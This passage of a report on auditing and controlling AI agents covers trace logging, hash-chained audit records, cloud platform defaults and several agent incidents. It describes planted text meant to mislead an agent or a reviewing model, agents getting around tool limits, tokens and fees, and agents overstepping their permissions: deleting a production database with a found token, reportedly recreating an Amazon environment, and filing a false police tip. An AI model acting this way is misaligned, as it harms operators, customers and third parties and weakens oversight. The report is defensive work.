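  execute_tool   issue_refund
    policy check   rule set 7, allowed
    payment        RF-5531, $80
  chat           model writes the answer
```

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many cloud providers and monitoring companies support, defines common formats for traces. Its conventions for generative AI include the three operation names in the tree and standard fields for the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens. A retailer that uses these conventions can combine records from different vendors' products without writing code to translate between each pair of formats.

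In early 2026 the project still classed these conventions as "in development", so field names could change between versions. A company should note which version its software uses and test its searches after every upgrade. The project also makes the text of prompts and tool results optional and advises against capturing it by default. This protects privacy, but a retailer that accepts the default will have a trace without the customer's message, so step 3 of the investigation will fail. The retailer will probably also have to add its own fields for the rule and the decision.

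A trace breaks wherever a service doesn't pass on its ID. An older payment system may have no field for a trace ID, but it usually has a reference field where the gateway can put it. The gateway should also check that an incoming trace ID belongs to the agent's current session. Otherwise faulty or compromised agent code could attach its calls to somebody else's task.

Longer chains of agents need evidence of how each agent got its authority. Tallam describes a 2026 proposal by Prakash for tokens that combine identity, narrowed permissions and provenance in a chain that agents can extend but not rewrite. If the refund agent delegates to the photo-checking agent, the second agent's token carries the history of that delegation. In Prakash's implementation, checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to omit the check. The implementation also rejected all 600 attempted attacks.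 Tallam notes that such a token still can't show that two permitted facts are dangerous together.

### Why the agent must not write its own record

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. An attacker could also plant an instruction for the agent to describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund. The agent can also be wrong without an attacker. In the disputed case, it might have mistakenly ended the conversation with "I've refunded your original card", and a log made from its messages would repeat the error.

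A model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of what drove its behaviour. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but should rely on the calls, inputs and results.

The gateway is a better place to write the record because every call it handles already stops there. It should write one entry before it passes on a payment and another when the response arrives. If the second entry is missing, staff know that the outcome is uncertain and can check the payment system. If the gateway can't write the first entry, it should refuse the payment.

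The gateway records only the calls that go through it. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In that evaluation, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were made through file edits, which the system's classifier never examined. A log written where the classifier runs would presumably have missed them too.

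The remedy is to compare two independent records. Every night, the retailer can match the payment system's list of refunds with the gateway's list of allowed calls. A refund with no matching call means someone or something bypassed the gateway. This check takes little work, and it works even if nobody predicted how the bypass would happen.

### Making later changes visible

People can also alter a record after the event. For example, the employee who wrote rule set 7 could try to hide the mistake by editing the log so that an older rule set appears to have allowed the refund.

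Append-only storage makes the log harder to tamper with because it allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has a lock whose strictest mode prevents even the account's main administrator from deleting a file before a set date. The retailer should also keep the log in a separate account that the agent's developers can't administer, and the agent's role shouldn't be able to read the log.

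A hash chain reveals changes that happen anyway. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If $r_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, each record's fingerprint also includes the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. If the employee changes record 2, $h_2$ no longer matches. He can compute a new $h_2$, but then $h_3$ doesn't match, and so on to the end of the log.

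Someone with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain. The retailer therefore has to regularly send the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach, such as an outside auditor's system. If it does this every hour, that person can rewrite at most the last hour without leaving evidence. Sending the number of records along with the hash makes it easier to detect entries deleted from the end. AWS CloudTrail, which records calls to AWS services, has a similar option that produces a signed file of hashes every hour. Each file refers to the previous one.

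A hash chain proves only that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it. If the gateway recorded the wrong customer on November 24, that record will still pass verification.

### How much data this produces

Suppose the retailer's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day with 40 tool calls each, and each record takes 4 kilobytes:

$$10{,}000 \times 40 \times 4\ \text{KB} = 1{,}600{,}000\ \text{KB} = 1.6\ \text{GB per day}.$$

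The records take up 584 GB a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of them costs about $12 a month. Services that index logs for fast searching charge much more, but plain storage is cheap enough that its cost doesn't justify failing to keep the records.

The total grows quickly if the log saves the complete prompt on every round, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If each round adds 4 KB, a task with 40 rounds takes up

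$$4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 4 \times 820 = 3{,}280\ \text{KB},$$

compared with 160 KB if the log saves each new item once and refers back to it. For 10,000 tasks, the difference is between 32.8 GB and 1.6 GB a day.

Engineers often reduce volume by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. A 1% sample gives a good estimate of how long a typical task takes, but it works badly for disputes. It has a 1% chance of including the customer's refund, and only about a 36% chance of including at least one of the 45 suspicious refunds.

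The retailer should keep the structured fields for every call. The full text is worth keeping for every task that moved money, changed a record, sent something out of the company or included a refusal. The retailer can keep just a sample of the full text for tasks that only looked something up, as long as it decides what to keep after each task ends, because it's impossible to tell at the start which conversations will end in a payment.

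Developers usually build monitoring software to discard data when it is overloaded, so that it doesn't slow down the main service. An audit system needs to keep the data, even if that slows the service. The two can share trace IDs, but the retailer shouldn't assume that its performance dashboard is also its audit log.

### Retention and the privacy cost

A log that contains prompts is a second copy of much of what the agent reads. Customers type their addresses into the chat, and some explain that they are returning a product because of an illness. Even if the context layer prevents one customer from seeing another's order, a developer with access to the traces can read both. AWS recommends encrypting logs as well as prompts, and points to Macie, its tool for finding personal data in stored files and logs. Macie finds the data only after it has been logged, so it is better to remove card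 numbers and passwords before writing the record.

Removing too much data from the audit record destroys evidence. If the software had replaced every card number with asterisks, nobody could have noticed that the refund went to a different card. It is better to replace each number with a code that is always the same for the same card, so the investigator can see that two cards differ without learning either number.

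Separating the fields from the text also helps, because more people need the fields and the fields contain less sensitive information. The retailer can require an open case number before anyone reads a conversation, and record who read it.

How long to keep records depends on how late a problem can be discovered. Cardholders often have about 120 days to dispute a payment, so deleting records after 30 days is too early. Memory poisoning can take even longer to discover. If the retailer had deleted the March conversation before the fraudster used his false approval in May, it could have seen that the agent's memory was wrong but not who had put the false statement there. Operators should therefore keep the text a memory came from for as long as they keep the memory.

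Under European data protection law, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and customers can in some cases demand deletion. This seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. One solution is to put only a hash of each conversation in the chain and store the conversation itself elsewhere, so that deleting the conversation leaves the chain intact. The hash should include a secret random value, which the retailer deletes along with the conversation. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short text such as a phone number by hashing every possibility.

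### A log that nobody reads

The retailer had all the evidence it needed on November 24 but did nothing until a customer complained nine days later. The time between a harmful action and its discovery is called the time to detection, and losses grow with it. If the fraudster hijacked five accounts a day and took $80 from each, he had $3,600 by December 2. If an alert had led staff to stop him within a day, the loss would have been about $400.

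Alerts work best when they test for something specific. An immediate alert makes sense when the card on a refund doesn't match the card on the order, when a payment has no gateway record, or when a log suddenly stops growing. AWS also offers anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns in logs. It may help with failures that nobody predicted, but it would probably miss five extra refunds of $80 among thousands.

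Overly broad alerts are about as useful as no alerts. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 daily tasks and correctly flags five frauds. Staff then receive about 105 alerts a day, of which fewer than 5% are real, and reviewing each one for ten minutes takes more than 17 hours. They will soon start closing alerts without reading them, just as tired approvers click "yes" without checking the request.

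A company can use another AI model to sort the alerts, but the log contains text from outsiders that could mislead this model too. For example, the fraudster could add "this refund has already passed fraud review" to his message. The reviewing model should therefore be able to move an alert up the queue but not close it.

Each alert should go to a named person with the authority to stop the agent. The retailer can test this by sending a forbidden but harmless refund through the system once a month, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they take to respond. Most companies will find the first result disappointing, but response time is a much better measure of detection than the number of events in the log.

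### AWS Assurance and evidence for auditors

Unlike the investigator, auditors want to know whether a control worked throughout the year, for example whether refunds above $100 always needed approval, so they need evidence that covers the whole period.

AWS Assurance appears to belong in this area, but there is too little public information to establish what it records, what it costs or how mature it is. Hinchcliffe mentions evidence collection among the functions around AWS's new agent products. A company shouldn't count on AWS Assurance for an audit until it can see which fields the service saves and for how long.

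Assurance Assistant, which AWS (2026) announced on July 1, has a similar name that may cause confusion. It uses AI to answer questions about the security and compliance of AWS's own services, citing AWS's compliance documents. It can help the retailer complete a questionnaire about its cloud provider, but it can't establish whether the refund agent followed the retailer's rules, because AWS's *Best practices for effective questions* excludes the customer's side from the tool's scope and leaves the customer responsible for its own controls.

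Audit Manager, AWS's older product for collecting evidence, gathers records automatically and sorts them by the requirements of a standard. The guide with the short list of log fields still recommends it, but AWS closed it to new customers on April 30, 2026. Existing customers can continue to use it, though AWS deletes the evidence in its managed storage after two years, so anyone who needs that evidence for longer has to export it.

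### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. A retailer's recruitment agent could therefore be covered, though its ordinary refund agent probably isn't.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different.

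The Act doesn't specify which fields most high-risk systems must log, and Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or append-only storage. A company could probably satisfy Article 12 with a log that would be inadequate for resolving the refund dispute, so the legal minimum is a poor design target.

The rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and on August 2, 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Companies should check the current legal text before planning around these dates.

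### The minimum default for the record

Recording should be on by default from an agent's first task, because some cloud logs are off in new accounts. The platform should save the structured fields for every call, including refused ones, and the full text of every task that changes something or sends data out. If it can't write the record, it should block payments, deletions and outgoing messages, but it can let the agent continue with harmless lookups.

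The company should write the log to append-only storage in a separate account, link the entries in a hash chain, and regularly copy the latest hash to a third location. It should remove card numbers and passwords from both the text and the structured fields. A reasonable starting point is to keep the text for six months and the structured fields for a year. The company can adjust these periods to fit its own disputes and legal duties.

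A developer shouldn't be able to deploy an agent without naming somebody to receive its alerts. Three alerts can be on for everybody because they require no knowledge of the business: an action in a connected service that has no matching gateway record, a log that has stopped receiving entries, and a change to the logging settings. The retailer has to add the alert for mismatched cards, since no cloud provider knows that the retailer's refunds should always go back to the card used for the purchase.

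## What AWS, Microsoft and Google switch on by default, and why

By default, a new AWS account would not enforce the $100 limit or keep most of the records used to resolve the disputed refund. Someone at the retailer would have had to set these up. Microsoft and Google sell similar controls and also leave much of the setup to the customer.

### Six controls on three platforms

Each entry in the table gives a control's availability, what a new customer gets by default, and whether the control covers agents that run outside the vendor's cloud. The AWS entries describe August to December 2026. The Microsoft and Google entries describe the first half of 2026, and both companies changed their agent products quickly that year, so a company choosing a platform should check those two columns again.

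| Control | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | AgentCore Identity: generally available. On for agents hosted on AgentCore. Can also register outside agents. | Entra Agent ID: entered preview in May 2025. On for agents published in Foundry. Can also register outside agents. | Agent identity: entered preview in late 2025. Off unless the developer selects it. Covers agents that Google hosts. |
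| Policy on each call | Policy in AgentCore: generally available. Off until the customer attaches it to a gateway. Covers outside agents that use the gateway. | Foundry's approval step for MCP tools: available. On. Covers Foundry agents only. | Agent Gateway: announced in April 2026. The customer has to set it up. Covers only traffic that passes through it. |
| Permission-aware retrieval | AWS Context: generally available. On once the customer creates a graph. Outside agents can connect through MCP. | Microsoft 365 Copilot: generally available, always on. Azure's search service for other agents, including outside ones: preview, and the developer sets it up. | Vertex AI Search: generally available. Off unless the customer selects it at the start. Outside agents can query it. |
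| Tool-call logging | CloudTrail data events: generally available at extra cost. Off. Cover outside agents that use the gateway. | Agent 365: on sale from May 2026. Off until the customer buys it. Outside agents need Microsoft's developer kit. | Data Access audit logs: generally available. Off for most services. Cover any caller of those services. |
| Prompt and response logging | Bedrock invocation logging: generally available. Off. Covers outside agents that call Bedrock models through one type of endpoint. | Foundry traces: available. The developer kit leaves out the text unless the developer asks for it. | Request-response logging: available. Off. Covers outside agents that call models on Google Cloud. |
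| Spending limits | Bedrock Gateway: preview, by invitation. The customer sets the limit. Covers spending on Bedrock models. | Azure budgets: generally available. Off. They send alerts but don't stop spending. Cover Azure charges only. | Cloud Billing budgets: generally available. Off. They send alerts but don't stop spending. Cover Google Cloud charges only. |

Whether a control applies to an agent hosted outside the provider's cloud depends mostly on which service the agent calls. If the retailer runs its refund agent on its own servers but sends tool calls through AgentCore Gateway, AWS can check and log those calls.

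AWS has two identity products for AI agents. It introduced the first, AgentCore Identity, in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon releases identity and access management service for agentic AI*. The second, the IAM identities announced at this year's re:Invent, is still in preview. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that the preview is free in all of AWS's commercial regions. The preview works with AgentCore's hosting service and gateway, and with EKS, which runs applications in containers.

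Microsoft divides the job among three products. Entra Agent ID extends the company's sign-in system to agents. Developers build agents on Foundry. Agent 365 lists a company's agents, including those built with other vendors' tools, and lets administrators restrict them. Microsoft priced Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year for 10,000 employees at the list price.

Foundry also has a stricter default than AWS for tool calls. It asks for approval before each call to an MCP tool unless the developer sets `require_approval` to "never". On AWS, agents can invoke any tool available through a gateway that has no policy engine, as Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns. But a developer whose refund agent has to work overnight, when nobody is available to approve calls, will choose "never", which removes the approval step without putting a $100 refund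 limit in its place.

Google's agent identity gives an agent its own cryptographic credentials. In the preview of late 2025, developers had to select it, and otherwise the agent shared an account with the project's other agents. In April 2026, Google announced Agent Registry, a list of approved agents and tools, and Agent Gateway, which applies policies to the calls between them. Google's Vertex AI Search doesn't apply the permissions on source documents by default. The customer has to select this option when creating the data store, so a team that skips it in a quick trial has to rebuild the store before adding personnel files.

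AWS's spending control is the only one in the table that stops requests. KBY Technologies reports that customers can set a dollar limit for each user, group or role, and CloudTrail records every change to a limit. Without that record, a manager could raise the limit without anyone noticing.

### What a new AWS account records

CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a gateway, from data events, such as using one. It automatically keeps 90 days of management events for a new account. It doesn't log data events by default, and logging them costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The retailer could therefore find out who set up the refund gateway but not that the agent used it on November 24.

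A customer who wants data events has to create a trail, which is a setting that delivers the records to storage. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of log entries in a short time, and advises customers to be mindful of how long they leave the logging on. This is poor advice for an audit record, which has to cover the day nobody expected to matter. The expense is small, too. AWS has for years charged ten cents per 100,000 data events. If each of the retailer's 400,000 daily tool calls produces one event, the charge is

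$$4 \times \$0.10 \times 365 = \$146 \text{ a year},$$

plus storage.

These records still wouldn't have resolved the refund dispute. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, which dates from AgentCore's preview, says that CloudTrail redacts the contents of requests and responses in gateway data events. An investigator would see that the agent called the gateway but probably wouldn't see the card number ending in 4417.

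Bedrock has a separate log for prompts and answers, which is also off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The customer switches it on separately in each region. It then saves the complete request and response, the model, the time and the role that made the call. This log would have included the message in which the fraudster asked for the refund to go to "my new card".

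The prompt log has several gaps that could surprise a company that relies on it:

- It covers only calls through an endpoint called `bedrock-runtime`. If a developer moves the agent to the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, the agent keeps working and its entries stop.
- It can deliver records only to storage in the same account. A retailer that wants them out of its developers' reach has to copy them elsewhere.
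- It identifies the role that made the call but not the customer. The agent's program has to add a customer or trace ID in an optional field.
- It includes the model's request for a refund but not the gateway's decision, so an investigator still needs the policy record.

The prompt log is also much larger than the list of tool calls. The retailer's complete prompts would total 32.8 GB a day, as calculated earlier, or about 12,000 GB a year. Sending that to CloudWatch would cost about $6,000 at fifty cents per gigabyte, a typical US price. Storing it as compressed files in S3 would cost much less.

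AWS has a good reason to leave the prompt log off, since the law may bar some companies from keeping everything their customers type. That reason doesn't apply to gateway events that omit the contents, so AWS could record these for every new agent and let customers opt out. The most likely obstacle is that AWS would have to charge customers for something they hadn't requested or provide it for free.

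### How earlier defaults changed security

Cloud companies have faced this problem before with storage. S3 buckets, which hold files in AWS's storage service, were private by default, but one wrong setting could open a bucket to the internet. In 2017 the security company UpGuard found records on 198 million American voters in a public bucket belonging to Deep Root Analytics, a political data firm.

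AWS introduced a setting that blocks public access to storage buckets in November 2018. Its web console began to apply the setting to new buckets by default, but scripts could still create buckets without it. AWS extended the default to all new buckets in April 2023, however the customer created them. Datadog, a monitoring company, found the block on 79% of the buckets it examined in 2024, up from 73% a year earlier. Some customers will have turned it on themselves, and the new default didn't change existing buckets, so the six-point rise is only a rough guide to the default's effect.

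The evidence from sign-in is stronger. Microsoft had for years offered multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Yet by Microsoft's count, only 11% of its business accounts used it in January 2020. In October 2019, the company had begun turning on a package called security defaults for new organisations. The package requires users to register for the second factor and blocks older sign-in methods that can't use it.

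In May 2022 Microsoft reported 80% fewer compromised accounts among organisations with the package than among its customers overall. It then extended the package to existing organisations that had never changed their settings, which it expected to protect another 60 million accounts. Because the comparison wasn't an experiment, the package may not explain the whole difference. Organisations that kept the defaults were probably newer and smaller, and attackers may have had less interest in them. Even so, 11% is very low for a well-known and effective control, which suggests that most companies won't switch on agent logging just because a manual recommends it.

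### What carries over to agents

Logging carries over almost completely, because recording a call rarely stops an agent from working. Separate identities mostly carry over too, though they can interrupt an agent's access. In early 2026, Foundry's agents shared one identity during development, and each got its own when the developer published it. The new identity didn't inherit the shared one's permissions, so an agent that worked in development could lose access to its database when published, until an administrator granted the permissions again.

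In October 2025, Microsoft began to require a second factor for changes to Azure made through its command-line tools. Scripts that signed in as an employee couldn't supply one, so their owners had to move them to accounts meant for software or ask for a postponement. The same rule would stop an agent that signs in with an employee's password. This is good in the long run, but it would interrupt important work, such as payroll, that depends on the agent.

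It is harder to set a default for tool calls than for storage. Hardly anyone needs a public bucket, so blocking public access suits nearly every customer, but each company needs its own refund limit. If a new gateway blocks every tool call, the agent can't do anything useful until someone writes rules, and a developer with a deadline may write a single rule that permits every call. The retailer would then have a policy engine, and would presumably pass Trend Micro's check for one, but would still have no refund limit.

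AWS offers the log-only mode that Dickson recommends in AgentCore's policy engine, alongside a blocking mode called enforce. Log-only mode is a gentler way to introduce rules. If a proposed rule would wrongly refuse 0.1% of the retailer's 400,000 daily calls, enforce mode would cause 400 failures a day, some of them halfway through a customer's return. In log-only mode, staff can find and fix the mistake before the rule blocks any calls.

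A cloud platform could start every new agent in enforce mode and run existing agents in log-only mode until a published date. This would resemble how AWS and Microsoft introduced their storage and sign-in changes. AWS gave four months' notice and changed only new buckets. Microsoft started with new organisations and waited more than two years before it approached existing ones.

Agents also add a risk that those earlier defaults weren't designed for. A private bucket usually becomes public because a person decided to open it, even if unwisely. A coding agent with administrator credentials can find the setting that is blocking it and change it. The agent's role therefore must not include permission to edit its own policy or logging. Hardly any agent needs that permission, so a platform could enforce this for every customer.

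### Why the platforms build these controls

AWS most often explains its defaults by saying that customers don't yet trust agents enough to put them to work. Faye reports that AWS executives say a lack of trust, rather than the models' ability, now keeps most agents in pilots. According to Albertson, Garman said at this year's keynote that companies without that trust would use agents only "for small tasks". Rebecca Knight, a host at the video outlet theCUBE, described the same hesitation and connected it with fear of data leaks (Faye, 2026, *AWS re:Invent takeaways*).

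This is plausible, but the sources aren't independent. AWS sells the remedy, and theCUBE discloses that it is a paid media partner for the conference, though it says sponsors have no editorial control. None of them says how many projects have stalled. Pilots also stall because they cost too much or don't work well, and theCUBE's analyst John Furrier ranks cost second, after security, among customers' concerns.

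Longer unattended work is a more convincing reason, because AWS sells agents designed for it. A year ago Amazon (2025) announced agents that can work autonomously for days. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* (2026) reports Garman's message this December that agents should be able to work without constant human supervision. An agent that makes one tool call a minute for three days makes 4,320 calls, many at night. Nobody will approve them one by one, so a company that sells such agents also needs to sell a way to check the calls automatically.

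Breaches have added urgency this year, but they can't explain why AWS started work on agent controls, because it had already introduced AgentCore Identity and announced its policy feature in 2025. Albertson writes that breaches made agent security a central topic in 2026, and AWS extended its Continuum security service to agents in December. Furrier also cites a figure from Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, that cyberattacks have risen 800% as attackers adopt language models, but gives no starting point or period. The figure concerns criminals' use of AI, which a limit on the retailer's own agent would do little to stop.

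Regulated companies are another obvious target. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announces Claude models that can run inside these companies' own data centres and agents that stay within their AWS environment. S&P Global (2026) judged that AgentCore's identity, audit and policy functions make agents more viable in regulated settings. Legal deadlines are probably a minor reason for targeting these companies, since the EU has agreed to postpone its logging duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but a bank's compliance department can already refuse an agent whose decisions nobody can explain.

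AWS can afford to offer some controls cheaply if they persuade customers to run more agents. An agent may start hundreds or thousands of database queries at once, while an analyst would run them one at a time, and AWS charges for the computing behind them. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, calls AWS a $184 billion company. If that is annual revenue, each 1% that agents add is worth $1.84 billion a year. S&P Global notes that AWS, unlike Microsoft and Google, doesn't usually sell directly into the security market, and suggests that its security work may be worth more as a way to help Amazon's AI business succeed.

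This motive explains two of AWS's choices less well. AWS charges for data events, so it loses revenue by leaving them off by default. Bedrock Gateway lets customers spend less on models, although a finance director who can cap the bill may approve more agents.

Controls also make customers less likely to leave. According to S&P Global, AWS's security products concentrate on what its customers keep on AWS. Forrester summed up the message of the 2025 conference as being that AI is best used as a managed service on AWS's cloud. If the retailer wanted to move its refund agent to Google, it could take the logic of its $100 rule, because Cedar is open source, but it would have to rewrite the rule because it refers to an AgentCore gateway. It would also have to rebuild its agent directory, its stored memories and its map of the business data.

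AWS supports customers who use several clouds. AgentCore Identity can register agents that run elsewhere, and AWS has begun to offer private connections to Google's cloud, with Microsoft's expected to follow. This makes AWS more useful to these customers but no easier to leave, because a company that manages its Google and Microsoft agents from AWS has one more reason to stay.

### Agents as customers

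In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Garman explains the strategy more broadly. "We think about agents as the customers," he told Furrier (2026), and he called them the "super users of the cloud today". In his view, agents need different infrastructure from people. They need a computer to be ready in milliseconds, whereas one of AWS's virtual servers once took 30 seconds to start. They also need enough business context to avoid spending money on irrelevant information.

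This is a useful description of demand, though Hinchcliffe cautions that automated internet traffic also includes crawlers and other bots. But it is misleading about whose interests matter, because the customer for access and audit controls is still the company. The retailer, not its refund agent, signs the contract with AWS and pays the bill. The agent would finish more tasks if the gateway allowed every call, but the retailer is paying for a gateway that refuses some of them.

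Hinchcliffe reads the strategy differently, as an attempt by AWS to govern the work that agents do as well as supply the computing, even when an agent uses another company's model. AWS Context would define what a company's data means, Greenlight would control what agents may do with it, and Bedrock Gateway would limit how much they may spend. Hinchcliffe thinks AWS is trying to make up for its weaker position in AI models by being strong in the parts of the system that businesses must get right.

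That reading fits the products better than Garman's phrase does. It also fits Microsoft, which already manages many companies' employee accounts and documents and now uses Agent 365 to manage their agents. However, AWS can't yet deliver everything it plans. AgentCore's policy feature has been generally available since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), but Greenlight, the new IAM identities and Bedrock Gateway are still in preview.

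## What recent agent incidents show about missing controls

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to work out which controls were missing. They involve a deleted database, two disruptions at Amazon, a false tip to the police and a theft of business records. Most of the people describing them have a product or a reputation to defend, and their accounts conflict in places.

### A token for web domains that could delete a database

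PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for tests, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
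2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it looked for a token, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The same token could also delete storage. Railway's programming interface asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

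The volume held production data, and its backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had noticed the loss quickly enough to alert Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

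Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, though the incident still badly disrupted PocketOS's customers that weekend.

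The two sides disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but this one covered the whole account, and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by workspace, project or environment, not by type of operation. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

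When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway already kept it for 48 hours in case the deletion was a mistake, but deletions through its API, which agents use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. This is a good remedy because it works whether a person, a model or a thief caused the deletion, as long as somebody notices within 48 hours. It can't help with a payment or an email that has already gone out.

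Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent used a command line and a token it found on disk, and connecting the agent to a safer server would not have removed either.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said that it had broken its rules and had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, though Crane calls this one a confession. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive "git" commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, so the rule as quoted didn't cover deleting a storage volume.

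### Two disruptions at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon had an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon attributes the disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't address the reported 13 hours or Kiro's reported decision, or explain how engineers noticed the problem.

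The Stack reports that Amazon described the engineer's role as having "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not yet require peer review. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but doesn't explain in its statement why this default failed to prevent the disruption.

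Amazon's remedy casts some doubt on its explanation. If the misconfigured role had been the whole problem, correcting it would have been enough, but Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access. That requirement is a check on how people use their permissions as well as on who has them. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent. The control would be much weaker if another agent could do the review.

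The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The Financial Times and Amazon therefore agree that a second event happened but disagree about which part of the company it affected.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but this was deleted from the later one. Meeting notes also mentioned generative AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", according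 to *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (Tom's Hardware).

Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the tool's bad advice was one of the steps. More convincingly, Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than they should have.

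The retail incident is the clearest context failure of the five. The AI tool didn't need permission to change anything, because a person who had that permission acted on its answer. A gateway that checked the tool's calls would probably have found nothing to block. If the answer had shown the date of the wiki page, the engineer might have checked it. A trial on a small part of the website could also have limited the damage. Amazon hasn't identified which of the four incidents this was, so outsiders can't attribute the six-hour outage to the wiki page.

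### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers agents that affected real websites during tests or use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-reading tool.

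In the best-known example, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on random web pages and perform them. On July 18, 2026, the agent reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted a tip to the police through a form. It said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

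The agent had access to the live web and could submit forms. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The rule about git commands had the same kind of gap. A list of prohibited actions leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A tool that could read pages but not send forms would have prevented the false tip even if no one had thought of police websites.

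The damage was small because the website marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. A more specific lie, such as one with a licence plate number, might have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The police didn't notice the tip. Anthropic found it on September 28, after 72 days, and the police say they heard about it on October 7 (Anthropic says October 8). Philadelphia's police department called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement published in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Anthropic had a record of what the agent did, but nobody acted on it during those 72 days. An alert whenever an agent sends a form to a government website would probably have shortened this to a day or two.

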